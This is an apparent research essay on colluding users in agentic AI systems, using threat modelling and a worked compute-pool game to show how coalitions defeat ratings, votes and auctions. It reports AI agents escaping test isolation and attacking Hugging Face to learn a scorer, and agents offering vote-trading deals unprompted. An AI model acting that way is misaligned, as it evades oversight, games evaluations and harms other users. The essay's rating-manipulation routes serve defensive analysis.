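# Colluding adversarial users in agentic AI systems, and how threat modelling can analyse them

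## Agents that act for many users, and what a threat model is

User collusion in agentic AI occurs when two or more people with ordinary access to a system of AI agents secretly coordinate their use of it at the expense of others the system serves. An agentic AI system is one or more AI models that pursue tasks over many steps with tools, memory and some freedom to decide. A user is any person or organisation whose instructions an agent accepts. People colluded in similar ways before AI agents, for example by rigging auctions or trading fake reviews. Agents change the setting because they act without supervision, and because one agent or a group of them may now work for many people whose interests differ. Analysts can study the problem before it causes damage through threat modelling, a practice from computer security in which they write down what needs protection, who might attack it and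 how they could succeed.

### Shared agents and delegated agents

An agent differs from a simple chatbot because it works in a loop. As Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government, a language model plans its next step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and plans again. Ordinary software surrounds the model. One layer, the harness, turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text, and it may stop at set points for a person's approval. Another, the scaffold, gives the model access to particular tools, services and memory. Since each observation feeds the next plan, anyone who can write something that an agent will read can influence what the agent does.

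Reid and colleagues call a system multi-agent when it contains two or more agents that can affect one another's actions or knowledge. The agents can be linked by a message, a call from one program to another, or a file that both read and edit. Two assistants that never exchange messages still form a multi-agent system if they both edit the same calendar. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in 2026 and found that organisations rarely build agents to coordinate with one another, apart from coding tools that send out helpers to work in parallel. They add that agents serving different members of staff may still interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

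A shared agent takes instructions from several users and often has one memory for all of them. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes a current example, the workspace agent, which a team can use in ChatGPT or the messaging service Slack. Each agent has its own files, code, tools and memory, and retains information between sessions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents*. By mid-2026, the agents could also answer relevant follow-up messages in a Slack thread after being mentioned once, and an agent's creator could choose whether it did so, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes*. A colleague who joins the thread later may therefore steer the agent without mentioning it.

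A delegated agent acts for one user among agents that act for others. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a working example, an internal platform where more than 100 agents each represent a human. (Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it.) A timer wakes every agent every few minutes, whether or not its user is present. The agents post in a public forum, send private messages, schedule meetings, pay each other in a currency and trade goods. They also vote one another's posts up or down, and an agent with a low score loses access to certain tools. The agents had built up several weeks of conversations and reputation before the researchers began testing. The platform is sandboxed, so the users probably had little at stake, but it has the parts a public version would need.

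A shared agent has to reconcile its users' conflicting instructions itself, and a bad instruction from one user may be stored in a memory that all of them rely on. Delegated agents have one user each, and conflicts between users play out in the agents' messages, trades and votes. Some systems combine the two arrangements. Reid and colleagues note that consumer agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes, which pursue open-ended requests with little supervision, have begun to appear as "users" of companies' customer-service agents. The company's agent is then a shared agent, and some of the parties it serves are delegated agents.

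### Cooperation, and a pool to try it on

Cooperation here means joint behaviour that leaves every participant better off than if nobody took part, although each could do better still by not taking part while the others do. For example, villagers cooperate when they all limit their herds to keep a shared pasture healthy, and cooperation fails when they overgraze it. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), which commissioned the Australian report, lists this "tragedy of the commons" in its summary among the failures to expect when agents serve parties with divergent interests. The group can end up worse off even when no agent malfunctions and each sensibly pursues its own user's goal.

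Groups that avoid this outcome usually have a way to detect cheats and respond to them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes a similar point about AI, stating that cooperation in many multi-agent systems depends on detecting adversarial actions and then avoiding or sanctioning whoever takes them.

An invented compute pool makes the mechanism concrete. Its rules are these:

1. Ten users each have one delegated agent. At the start of every round each agent holds 10 units of money.
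2. Each agent pays any part of its 10 units into the pool and keeps the rest for its user.
3. The pool buys computing time in bulk. The discount triples the value of the contributions, and the pool shares the result equally among its member agents, whatever each of them paid.
4. After each round the agents see what every member paid, and each agent rates every other agent between 0 and 1.
5. The pool averages the ratings that each agent receives. It excludes any agent whose average falls below 0.5, and an excluded agent neither pays nor receives anything in later rounds.

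Economists call the first three rules a public goods game. With all ten members present, each unit contributed is worth three units to the group but only 0.3 to the user whose agent contributed it, so each user is tempted to hold back. The last two rules provide a way to detect and punish agents that do. They resemble the voting on Microsoft's platform, but the penalty is cruder. The rules don't require agents to rate honestly.

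### The parts of a threat model

Security engineers use threat models to decide which attacks a defence must withstand and which to leave out. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes a threat model as a formal characterisation of the attacker: who might attack and why, what they can do, what guarantees the system should still provide, and how an attack on those guarantees could plausibly proceed. In everyday engineering, threat modelling can be quite informal. In GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo*, a guide for the software company's own developers, the developer first marks on a diagram where untrusted input enters and where zones of different trust meet. The developer then takes the attacker's point of view, assumes the worst, ranks the threats by likelihood and impact, and assigns somebody to follow up on each.

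Such descriptions consist mostly of seven parts. The table lists them for the compute pool with a single adversarial user, meaning a user who has ordinary access and uses it to harm other users.

| Part | What the analyst records | The compute pool, with one adversarial user |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | What needs protection | The pooled computing time, and each user's access to it |
| Adversary | Who might attack | One of the ten users |
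| Capability | What the adversary can do | Set one agent's payments and its ratings of the other nine |
| Knowledge | What the adversary knows | The rules, and every member's past payments |
| Goal | What the adversary wants | A full share of the computing time for no payment |
| Path | The steps from capability to goal | Pay nothing, collect a share, keep an average rating of at least 0.5 |
| Countermeasure | What blocks the path | Nine peers see the missing payment and rate the agent low, and the pool excludes it |

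In this threat model, the adversary gets one free round and then loses its place, provided the other nine agents rate honestly. The countermeasure works only against the adversary described in the second row. If several users act together, the capability row changes as well, because coalition members also rate one another.

The adversary row needs particular care in systems with many agents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent language-model systems, distinguishes four starting positions. An external adversary controls content or services outside the system. A user-level adversary works through an authorised user interface. A member adversary controls one or more of the participants, and an infrastructure adversary controls common machinery such as the coordinator or the shared data store. Colluding users of a shared agent fit the user-level position. Colluding users with delegated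 agents come closer to member adversaries, since each of them directs a participant. According to the survey, starting position alone does not determine what an adversary can do, and the analyst should also state persistence, meaning how long the adversary's foothold lasts. Persistence matters a good deal for the pool, because a user who can return under a new name after exclusion is a different threat from one who cannot.

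Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that when attackers control several machines in a network, security engineers usually assume the worst case, in which all those machines collude under one very powerful adversary. They suggest that a similar assumption may suit multi-agent systems. It is a safe basis for a defence, because a system that survives the single adversary should also survive a looser conspiracy with the same access. It is less useful for understanding how people collude, because it leaves out difficulties that a single adversary doesn't have. Several users have to find each other, agree on a plan and trust one another to stick to it, and any of them may have reasons to back out.

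### Static, social and interaction levels

In a threat model, the questions about colluding users fall into three groups, based on what the analyst has to examine. This grouping is not an established standard.

At the static level, the analyst examines the system as designed, including its components, how data flows between them, and who may do what. The analyst looks for trust boundaries, the points where data or instructions pass between parties that the designer trusts to different degrees. GitLab's diagram belongs to this level. A similar diagram of the compute pool would show that every member can write ratings and that ratings enter the average unchecked.

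That diagram does not show whether ten accounts belong to ten strangers or whether one person owns four of them. At the social level, the analyst therefore asks who stands behind each agent, how those people are connected and what they want. In the pool, the analyst would want to know which users work for the same company, or who would gain if a particular member lost its place. For a shared agent in an office, the organisation chart may be more informative than the permissions.

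The interaction level covers what can happen over a sequence of moves and replies. Ratings change in response to payments, exclusions shrink the group, and the remaining agents may pay more or less in the next round because of what they saw in the last. An analyst who knows every permission and friendship in the pool may still not know whether contributions will have collapsed by round twenty. To find out, someone has to work through the game, simulate it or run it.

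Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) make a loosely similar division in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. They criticise the testing of AI systems for concentrating on flaws in single models, and they recommend threat modelling across "technical, social, and emergent behavioral dimensions", but do not give a worked method. The match is only loose because emergent behaviour is collective behaviour that no one component shows by itself, whereas the interaction level also covers moves that a coalition has planned in detail. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues similarly write that models of the attacker must move beyond static abstractions and account for influence that spreads through agents' interactions.

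### Multi-agent security as a research subject

Multi-agent security studies threats that arise or worsen because agents interact. It starts from the premise that agents that are each safe on their own can form an unsafe system. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trace the field's introduction to a 2023 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. It took shape as a research subject in 2025. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* came out in February of that year. In April, the software-security organisation OWASP published a guide for practitioners, *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025). In May, the first version of *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* set out a research agenda. The current version of that paper lists threats including secret collusion between agents and free-riding that erodes cooperation.

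In *Multi-Agent Security*, a description of research it would like to fund, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks how robust cooperation is to attacks such as "the injection of a small number of malicious agents". A malicious agent may belong to a malicious user, or to a careless one whose agent someone else has taken over, and anyone deciding whom to exclude needs to know which.

Later work considers a broader range of threats but does not quite reach colluding users. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for threat models that cover both multi-agent systems and teams of humans and agents, including how trust forms and how malicious behaviour spreads. The Australian report by Reid and colleagues examines failures between agents in far more detail, but it excludes cases in which a human principal, the person for whom an agent acts, breaks the agreed rules. It also does not directly analyse dealings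 between consumers' agents. A compute pool among private individuals, some of whom collude to cheat, is outside the report's scope for both reasons.

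## What counts as collusion among users

Suppose three members of the compute pool agree in a private chat that their agents will pay nothing in the next round. Most people would call this collusion, but they might hesitate if the three had announced the plan to the whole pool, or if all three accounts belonged to one person. Researchers would disagree about such cases because they define collusion differently. Most of their definitions concern AI agents or firms and need some adjustment to fit people who direct agents.

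### Rival definitions

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the broadest definition, sorting failures by the agents' goals and by what the designer intended. Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but fail to cooperate, and they conflict when different goals keep them from cooperating. Collusion is cooperation where the designer wants none. A summary in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* calls it "undesirable cooperation in contexts like markets". Markets are the standard case because buyers benefit when sellers compete. Members of the compute pool ought to cooperate, but a few can still cooperate against the rest. *Colosseum* (2026), which examines systems designed for cooperation, also traces collusion to undesirable cooperation.

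In ordinary speech, to collude is to make a secret agreement. *A Taxonomy of Collusion in Information Systems*, by Armbruster, Kannengießer and colleagues, uses a similar definition, in which people, organisations or software collude when they covertly work together to gain an unfair advantage or harm someone else. In its opening example, ride-hailing drivers arrange on online forums to log off together, and the pricing algorithm responds to the shortage of drivers by raising fares.

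*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie et al., 2025) adds further conditions. In its threat model, two or more agents collude when they "secretly coordinate their actions in ways that deviate from the system designer's intended rules". The coordination must also aim to subvert the system's goals, such as fairness or safety, and benefit the colluders at others' expense. It may be explicit, through messages or a leader, or tacit, arising from shared incentives or from agents adapting to one another without direct communication. Including tacit coordination makes "secretly" hard to interpret, since agents that never communicate have no agreement to hide.

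*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) leaves secrecy and intention out of its definition of collusion, and *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) restates the reasoning. Collusion commonly has three components: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at the expense of others. Foxabbott and colleagues dropped secrecy because the victims suffer the same harm without it, and intention because they did not want to assume that artificial systems have any.

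They model the agents as players in a partially observable stochastic game, in which everyone acts simultaneously over several stages and sees only part of the true state. Let C be a group of at least two colluders and V a group of one or more victims, with no agent in both. Let π and π′ be two joint policies, each a complete set of strategies for all the agents, and let Uᵢ(π) be agent i's payoff when everyone follows π. Then π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if

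- Uᵢ(π′) < Uᵢ(π) for every victim i in V, and
- Uⱼ(π′) > Uⱼ(π) for every colluder j in C.

It is strongly collusive if π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could do better by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs.

### The formal definition in the compute pool

Let π be the policy in which all ten agents pay their full 10 units. The pool turns the 100 units into computing time worth 300, and each user gets 30. Suppose three users agree to withhold payment for one round, before the pool can exclude anyone. The other seven pay 70 units, which become 210, and each user gets 21. Each of the three also keeps its 10 units and ends up with 31. Compared with π, each of the three gains 1 unit and each of the seven loses 9, so the arrangement is weakly collusive. It is not strongly collusive in a single round, because full payment is not an equilibrium there. Any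 member could raise its payoff from 30 to 37 by withholding alone.

If a fourth user joins the plan, the pool's output falls to 180 and each share to 18. The six who paid are worse off than before. But the four have 28 each, less than the 30 they would have had if everyone had paid, so their plan no longer counts as collusion relative to full payment. Real conspirators can make this mistake, and a definition that requires every colluder to gain excludes them. It also excludes a member who accepts a loss inside the system in return for money outside it, unless the analyst includes that money in the payoff.

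The definition also has the opposite fault of treating the pool's intended defence as collusion. Suppose one agent withholds payment and the other nine tolerate it. The nine get 27 each and the cheat gets 37. If the nine rate the cheat low enough for the pool to exclude it, they share 270 in the next round and get 30 each, while the cheat has only its own 10. The nine have gained at the cheat's expense, so excluding it is weakly collusive relative to tolerating it.

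Rose and colleagues object instead that the definition requires known payoffs, and it is not clear that language models have consistent preferences from which to derive them. They would let an outside party, such as the platform's operator, decide which actions are harmful. They also consider communication essential, because without it agents are merely coordinating or cooperating. They define collusion as two or more agents communicating and being induced by that communication to take harmful actions. Communication can pass through intermediaries or consist of observing what others did earlier. Ideally, the analyst would show that the agents would have acted differently without it. This requires rerunning events with messages removed, which is often impossible, so Rose and colleagues accept a correlation instead.

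Their objection about payoffs is weaker for users, who have interests of their own, often in money or access. Their reliance on observed communication is a bigger problem, because a monitor may record every message between agents and still miss a phone call between the people who direct them.

### Is collusion just cooperation that somebody dislikes?

The trouble with the exclusion rule suggests a sceptical view, that collusion has no structure of its own and people use the word only to express disapproval. If nine members vote out a cheat, he could complain that they ganged up on him. Two companies that agree to keep prices high form a cartel, while two that agree to share safety research may win praise, though both pairs have stopped competing in some respect. On this view, skills don't distinguish collusion from teamwork either. To cheat as a group, agents would need to divide up work,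 share findings and follow a common plan, which developers train them to do. If the sceptic is right, no technical test will separate the two until somebody says which outcomes are acceptable.

One reply is that colluders have something to hide, whereas agents that write a program together can tell anyone what they are doing. Secrecy also seems to explain why some partnerships count as collusion and others do not. Suppose one agent checks another's work and finds that it cut corners. The checker colludes against the person who relies on them both if it stays silent, but cooperates with that person if it openly reports the problem.

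The sceptic can answer that collusion does not depend on secrecy. Friends who plan a surprise party have a secret agreement, but nobody would accuse them of collusion unless the guest of honour hated parties. Unwanted coordination can also take place in the open. Secrecy may still be a good practical guide, as a tactic that colluders are likely to use, because coordination that the people in charge would stop has to remain hidden for as long as they are able to stop it.

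The sceptic is right that somebody has to judge what is harmful, but in an agentic system that judgement need not depend on one person's taste, because the system usually has rules and a purpose that users knew when they joined. The purpose matters because rules are often incomplete. The pool's rules allow an agent to pay nothing and to rate others as its user pleases, so the three users who withhold payment break no rules, but they undermine the pool's purpose, which is to buy computing time together. Rules can also be too broad. If an operator forbade members to discuss its charges, it would be odd to call them colluders for complaining together in public.

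### Six hard cases

The table applies four of the definitions to cases that divide them.

| Case | Undesirable cooperation | Secret agreement | Ren and colleagues | Foxabbott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users openly bargain as a group | Depends on who judges | No | No | Yes, if they gain and others lose |
| Friends secretly plan a surprise party | No | Yes | No | No |
| Strangers copy an exploit from a forum without agreeing | Unclear, as they may not be cooperating | No | Perhaps, as tacit coordination | Yes, if they gain and others lose |
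| One person runs ten accounts | Yes, between the accounts' agents | No, as there is nobody to agree with | Yes, between the accounts' agents | Yes, if each agent is a player |
| A user and an agent work against a third party | Yes | Only if an agent can make an agreement | No, as there is only one agent | Only if the user and the victim are players |
| Agents coordinate though no user asked | Yes | Disputed | Probably | Only if an agent or other player loses |

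Four pool members might bargain openly by announcing that they will withhold payment unless they get the evening slots. The other members can then refuse, negotiate or leave. Concealment takes those options away, which is a reason to include it in a definition meant for security. The case of the ride-hailing drivers is less clear. Even if anyone can read their forum, a passenger facing a higher fare has no reason to know about it. It makes sense to judge concealment from the position of the people left worse off.

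Colleagues planning a surprise party might ask a shared office agent to hide a calendar entry from another of its users. They might make the same request if they were planning to push that user out of her job. The permissions and the agent's actions would be the same in both cases, and only the users' purpose would make the second case collusion.

Whether strangers who copy an exploit are colluding depends mainly on whether each relies on the others. If a forum post describes a fault that gives any account free computing time, a thousand readers can use it without caring who else does. Their combined harm may be large, but they are not coordinating. But if the trick works only when enough people join in, each reader is relying on the rest, even if they never exchange messages. Economists have long studied something similar, called tacit collusion. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* (Green, Marshall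 and Marx, 2013) gives examples in which a market's few sellers can achieve collusive profits without communicating, and others in which they would have to communicate. Armbruster and colleagues also recognise tacit collusion, in which the parties observe one another and infer a shared strategy. Of the eight legal cases they classify in detail, six involved explicit agreement and two were tacit.

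One person who runs ten accounts has what security researchers call Sybil identities, which are accounts that falsely appear to belong to different users. Definitions of collusion that count agents treat this person as ten conspirators. The two situations are very different for the people involved, because a single owner has nobody to recruit or pay and nobody who could betray them. Sybil identities and collusion can also occur together. For example, three people who run ten accounts between them form a coalition of three with seven extra identities.

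When a user directs an agent to deceive a third party, it is more useful to call this lone misuse than collusion, because the agent extends one user's reach and no second user has to agree. Armbruster and colleagues' definition would cover the pair, since it allows people and software to conspire with each other. It is also lone misuse when one user persuades a shared agent to favour him over his colleagues, but it would become user collusion if a second user helped, for instance by knowingly confirming the first user's false claim. Large operations can be lone misuse too, because a group that acts as one organisation counts as a single user, however many people and agents it employs. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how one such group, the hacking group GTG-1002, used Anthropic's model Claude for cyber espionage by spreading harmless-looking subtasks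 across several agents.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes large-scale coordination that no user had asked for. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated during a hacking test found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. This was agent collusion, meaning harmful coordination between agents whether or not any user asked for it, but it was not user collusion, because OpenAI had launched all the agents and no second user was involved. The agents' payoffs are a poor guide to classifying this case. Rose and colleagues note that the collusion left no agent worse off, and METR found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

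Agent collusion can turn into user collusion when the users find out about it and let it continue. Suppose two sellers delegate pricing to agents, which drift into matching high prices. If both sellers notice, and each leaves his agent running because he expects the other to do the same, the users are now sustaining coordination that the agents began. An investigator would struggle to prove this, since neither seller has done anything except fail to intervene.

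### A working definition for users

User collusion is coordination between two or more users that goes against the system's rules or purpose and is concealed from those it harms. Users coordinate when each acts in reliance on what the others will do, whether or not they exchange messages. A person using several accounts or agents still counts as one user, so they cannot collude alone. Others may know about the plan, and even the operator may take part, as long as those it harms do not know. Colluders need not profit, so the definition includes the four pool members who misjudged their numbers, as well as users who act out of spite or for a bribe.

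This precise definition excludes some serious threats. Sybil identities, lone misuse, agent collusion and the uncoordinated copying of exploits can all do as much damage, and a defender has to plan for them separately. Because the definition requires concealment, it also stops covering a coalition that the pool's members have discovered but lack the votes to remove, even though the harm continues. The "purpose of the system" can also be vague, especially for a shared office agent. Two managers who quietly ask it to put their projects first may be colluding or playing office politics, depending on what the organisation set the agent up to do.

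The definition of collusion affects where an analyst looks. With the payoff definition, the analyst compares what each party gains and loses, and has to choose a baseline. With a definition based on secrecy, the analyst looks mainly for hidden channels. With Ren and colleagues' definition, the analyst looks for agents whose behaviour departs from the designer's rules. An analyst studying user collusion also needs to know about the people, including ties and conversations that the system never records.

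The pool's records might show three agents that pay nothing and rate one another highly. The accounts could belong to one person, to three conspirators, or to three strangers who each noticed what the others were doing and copied it. An identity check would stop the single owner but not the conspirators. A reward for informing on accomplices might turn the conspirators against one another, but it wouldn't affect a single owner, who has no accomplices. Changing the pool's rules so that withholding payment is no longer profitable would work in all three cases.

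## How a coalition of users breaks cooperation among agents

The compute pool deters cheats by excluding them. Exclusion depends on ratings, but colluding users can have their agents rate one another as highly as they like. Whether this lets them avoid exclusion depends on how many users collude and how the pool counts ratings.

### What withholding pays

Let cᵢ be the amount that user i's agent pays in a round, from 0 to 10. With all ten members present, user i ends the round with

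Uᵢ = (10 − cᵢ) + 3(c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀)/10.

The bracket at the front is the money the agent kept, and the rest is the user's share of the computing time. Public goods experiments commonly use this formula with other numbers. For example, *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gave each of five AI agents 20 tokens a round and multiplied the contributions by 1.6.

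If k users withhold everything and the rest pay in full, each user's share falls from 30 units to 30 − 3k. Each withholder also keeps its own 10 units, for a total of 40 − 3k. When three users withhold, they gain 3 units between them, the other seven lose 63 between them, and the group's total falls from 300 to 240.

A lone user who free-rides gains 7 units once, but is then excluded and gets 10 units instead of 30 in every later round. If each round leads to another with probability p, free-riding lowers the user's expected total whenever p is above 7/27, or about 26%. A coalition is more dangerous because it may be able to remove this penalty.

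### How friends' ratings defeat exclusion

Suppose honest agents rate each member 1 if it paid and 0 if it did not, while colluders always rate each other 1. Each member has nine raters, so a colluder that did not pay averages (k − 1)/9 in a coalition of k. The pool excludes any member whose average is below 0.5.

| Users who withhold and collude | Each colluder's payoff | Each honest user's payoff | Group total | Colluder's average rating | Result |
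|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 27 | 280 | 0/9 | Excluded |
| 2 | 34 | 24 | 260 | 1/9 | Excluded |
| 3 | 31 | 21 | 240 | 2/9 | Excluded |
| 5 | 25 | 15 | 200 | 4/9 | Excluded |
| 6 | 22 | 12 | 180 | 5/9 | Stays |

Six colluders can protect one another, but they get only 22 units of computing time each, less than the 30 they would have had by contributing. Having only some of the six withhold doesn't help, because the six together lose 18 units for every 10 they withhold. Withholding benefits coalitions of up to three, but protection takes at least six. The pool is therefore quite robust against colluders who want computing time, though not against six who have an outside reason to damage it.

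A small change in the rating rule removes that safety. Suppose members can trade blocks of computing time with each other, and the pool averages the ratings from all trades. Three colluders each trade 20 times with each partner, perhaps passing the same block back and forth, while each honest member trades once with each colluder. Each colluder then has 40 ratings of 1 and seven of 0, an average of 40/47, or 0.85, and keeps its place. Four trades with each partner would have been enough. Two colluders could also keep their places by trading eight times with each other, and each would earn 34 units per round, more than each member of a trio. The designer may have counted every trade to reward experience, but this rule also lets two colluders outvote the eight honest members.

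### When honest agents follow the average

So far the honest agents have kept contributing whatever happens, but people often don't. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) found in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* that about half of their human participants were willing to contribute more when others contributed more. Agents that learned from human behaviour, or whose users told them not to be exploited, may do the same.

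Suppose each honest agent pays whatever the average member paid in the previous round. Three protected colluders pay nothing, so the average is always 70% of what each honest agent paid. The honest agents pay 10 units in the first round, 7 in the second and 4.9 in the third. By the tenth they pay about 0.4. If each honest agent pays c, an honest user gets 10 + 1.1c and a colluder gets 10 + 2.1c, so as c shrinks both payoffs fall towards 10, the amount everyone would have without a pool.

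The colluders also lose, since in the second round they get 24.7 each, already below the 30 they gave up. The scheme makes sense only to users who plan to leave after a round, who fail to foresee the reaction, or who gain from the pool's failure in some other way, as a competitor that sells computing time might.

Seyedin and colleagues' experiment suggests that real agents respond less mechanically. Without a manager to punish anyone, four agents running Anthropic's Claude kept a fifth, running Alibaba's Qwen, at 99.5% cooperation over 20 rounds, although all-Qwen groups contributed nothing when they could not talk. In mixed groups that contained both Qwen and Grok, another poor cooperator, those two drifted towards contributing nothing by the end, yet the groups' overall cooperation fell by less than 20 percentage points. This result concerns the number of defectors more than collusion,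 because the two uncooperative agents had not been told to conspire and no users were directing them. It also rests on only five trials per setup.

### Coalitions in games, auctions and agreement protocols

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In 1959 Robert Aumann proposed a stricter test, strong equilibrium, in which no group of players can change strategies together so that all of its members gain. If nobody pays in a single round of the pool, the result is a Nash equilibrium, since anyone who paid alone would lose. But it is not a strong equilibrium, because if four users all agreed to pay, they would get 12 each instead of 10.

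The four would have trouble keeping their agreement, because each could do better by letting the other three pay. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) counts only joint deviations that are themselves stable against further betrayal within the group. By this definition, the round in which nobody pays is coalition-proof, and many conspiracies fail because the conspirators would cheat each other. The pair who trade ratings in the compute pool are more stable than most, because each needs the other's ratings again next round and giving them takes almost no effort.

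A system in which no participant can gain by lying alone can still reward two who lie together. The best-known example is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, a family of auctions and group decision procedures. Participants state how much each outcome is worth to them, the mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total stated value, and each participant pays for the loss its presence causes the others. A participant acting alone can never do better than by stating its true values.

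Suppose the pool auctions two evening slots this way. Ada values the pair at 10 and a single slot at nothing. Ben wants only the early slot and Cy only the late one, and each values his slot at 3. If all three are honest, Ada wins both slots and pays 6. If Ben and Cy secretly agree to bid 11 each, they win and pay nothing. Without Ben, the best outcome for the others would still be worth 11, from Cy's bid, so Ben's presence appears to make them no worse off. The same holds for Cy. If Ben had exaggerated alone, he would have won but paid 7 for a slot worth 3 to him. Ausubel and Milgrom (2006) discuss this weakness in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*.

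One person can act as both colluders by registering two accounts. If Dee wants both slots and values them at 6, she would lose to Ada by bidding honestly. But if each of her two accounts bids 11 for one slot, she gets both for free. The auctioneer sees the same bids as it would from two colluding users, but Dee has no partner who might back out. *The Effect of False-Name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2004) analyses such bids.

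In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagined generals who must agree on one plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. They showed that n participants can tolerate f traitors only if n is at least 3f + 1, so ten participants can tolerate three traitors but not four. With three participants and one traitor, a general may hear "attack" from the commander while the other general claims the commander said "retreat", and he can't tell which of them is lying.

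The one-third limit assumes that every message arrives, that recipients know who sent it and can tell if one is missing, and that nobody can sign messages. If participants have signatures that can't be forged, the loyal ones can reach agreement despite any number of traitors. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) shows that the limit returns, even with signatures, when messages may take unpredictably long. Each account counts as a separate participant, so a person with four accounts counts as four traitors. The proofs also guarantee only that loyal participants reach the same decision, so all ten agents in the pool could agree on a table that the colluders had filled with false ratings.

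The loyal generals in these proofs follow their instructions exactly, but language-model agents can be persuaded not to. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which three honest agents and one hidden attacker exchanged messages and chose positions on a line. The honest agents had ten rounds to gather at one position. They succeeded in 95% of runs when a fourth honest agent replaced the attacker, 86% when the attacker was prompted to obstruct them, and 83% when it was trained to. With some mixes of personalities, though, the honest agents agreed more often when an attacker was present. One traitor in four is within the theoretical limit, but the agents were not running an agreement protocol, so the results don't contradict the theorem. The experiment also had only one attacker, so it did not test collusion.

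### Four routes around enforcement

The fake trades in the pool are one example of a more general attack. Systems that sustain cooperation have to learn who cheated, decide how to respond, and carry out that response. A coalition can interfere by faking reputations, capturing votes, shielding cheaters from punishment or poisoning shared information.

False reputation is the easiest to find outside the laboratory. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a public registry on several blockchains where clients leave feedback about AI agents. The registry doesn't let an agent's owner or operator rate it, but they can do so from a second account. By the paper's measure, 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, behaved like coordinated Sybil accounts. Fabricating or destroying a reputation typically cost less than six cents. On the Base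 blockchain, removing the suspect feedback left 87% of rated agents with no valid feedback. These figures show how cheaply coordinated ratings can distort a live system, but they are weak evidence of how many separate users collude, because most of the accounts may belong to a few people. One person may not even need to operate the accounts by hand. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) covers cases where a single language-model agent runs several seller identities, with differently worded but equally fraudulent listings.

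*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy that ignores how much members of a coalition pay each other. Suppose a buyer has spent 10 dollars with Ann, whom she trusts, and Carl has spent 2 dollars with Ann and 100 with Dan. In the simplest version, Carl's purchases add at most 2 to Dan's rating for this buyer, the smallest of the three amounts. If Carl and Dan are colluding, the 100 dollars stay between them and cost them almost nothing, but they have lost the 2 dollars Carl paid Ann. In simulations with payment records from 813 buyers, a looser version that predicted purchases better forced an attacker to spend about 20% of what the targeted buyers had spent. Under a standard rule that counts how many similar buyers used a seller, the attacker had to spend 0.9%.

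The remedy assumes that the attacker controls none of the sellers the buyer already pays. This is reasonable against someone who opens a hundred new accounts, but much less so against user collusion, because an established seller can join the coalition. If Ann joins, Carl gets his 2 dollars back and can afford to pay her much more.

A coalition can use captured votes to attack others as well as to protect itself. In the original pool, where each rater counts once, five colluders could pay their share every round and rate the other five members 0. After one round, each victim would have only four good ratings out of nine and lose its place, while the colluders would keep perfect scores because they had paid. The colluders would still get only 30 each, but they might value having the evening slots to themselves or seeing their competitors reduced to 10.

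AI agents sometimes try to trade votes without a user asking them to. In Seyedin and colleagues' experiment, groups of agents elected a manager who could punish and reward the others. When the post paid no salary, only Claude and Qwen agents privately offered deals. When it paid 5 tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents also began to offer them, but GPT-4o agents did not. The agents honoured only 18% of the deals the researchers could trace from vote to reward. Users who coordinate by phone and give their agents firm instructions might do better, but the experiment did not test this.

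A coalition may not need a majority if it can control how a proposal looks to voters. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes a simulated fishery in which agents wrote their own laws as short programs and voted on them. Rehm then replayed a vote on a law that removed a member. Agents approved it 8% of the time when a preview named the member who would be removed immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Giving voters the full program didn't close the gap, even though most of them described the removal in their own words. Two or three users who draft the rules could exploit this by writing an exclusion that looks harmless at the time of the vote.

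A coalition can shield a known or suspected cheat from punishment. In the pool, its members do this by giving the cheat good ratings. Where a system relies on members to report cheats, colluders can keep quiet, so rewarding informers may help. Where one agent is in charge of punishment, the coalition needs to control only that agent. In Seyedin and colleagues' game, only the manager saw each member's payment, so a coalition that won the election would control both the evidence and the penalty. It might keep that control for a long time, since groups built on a single model never replaced their manager in 27 elections.

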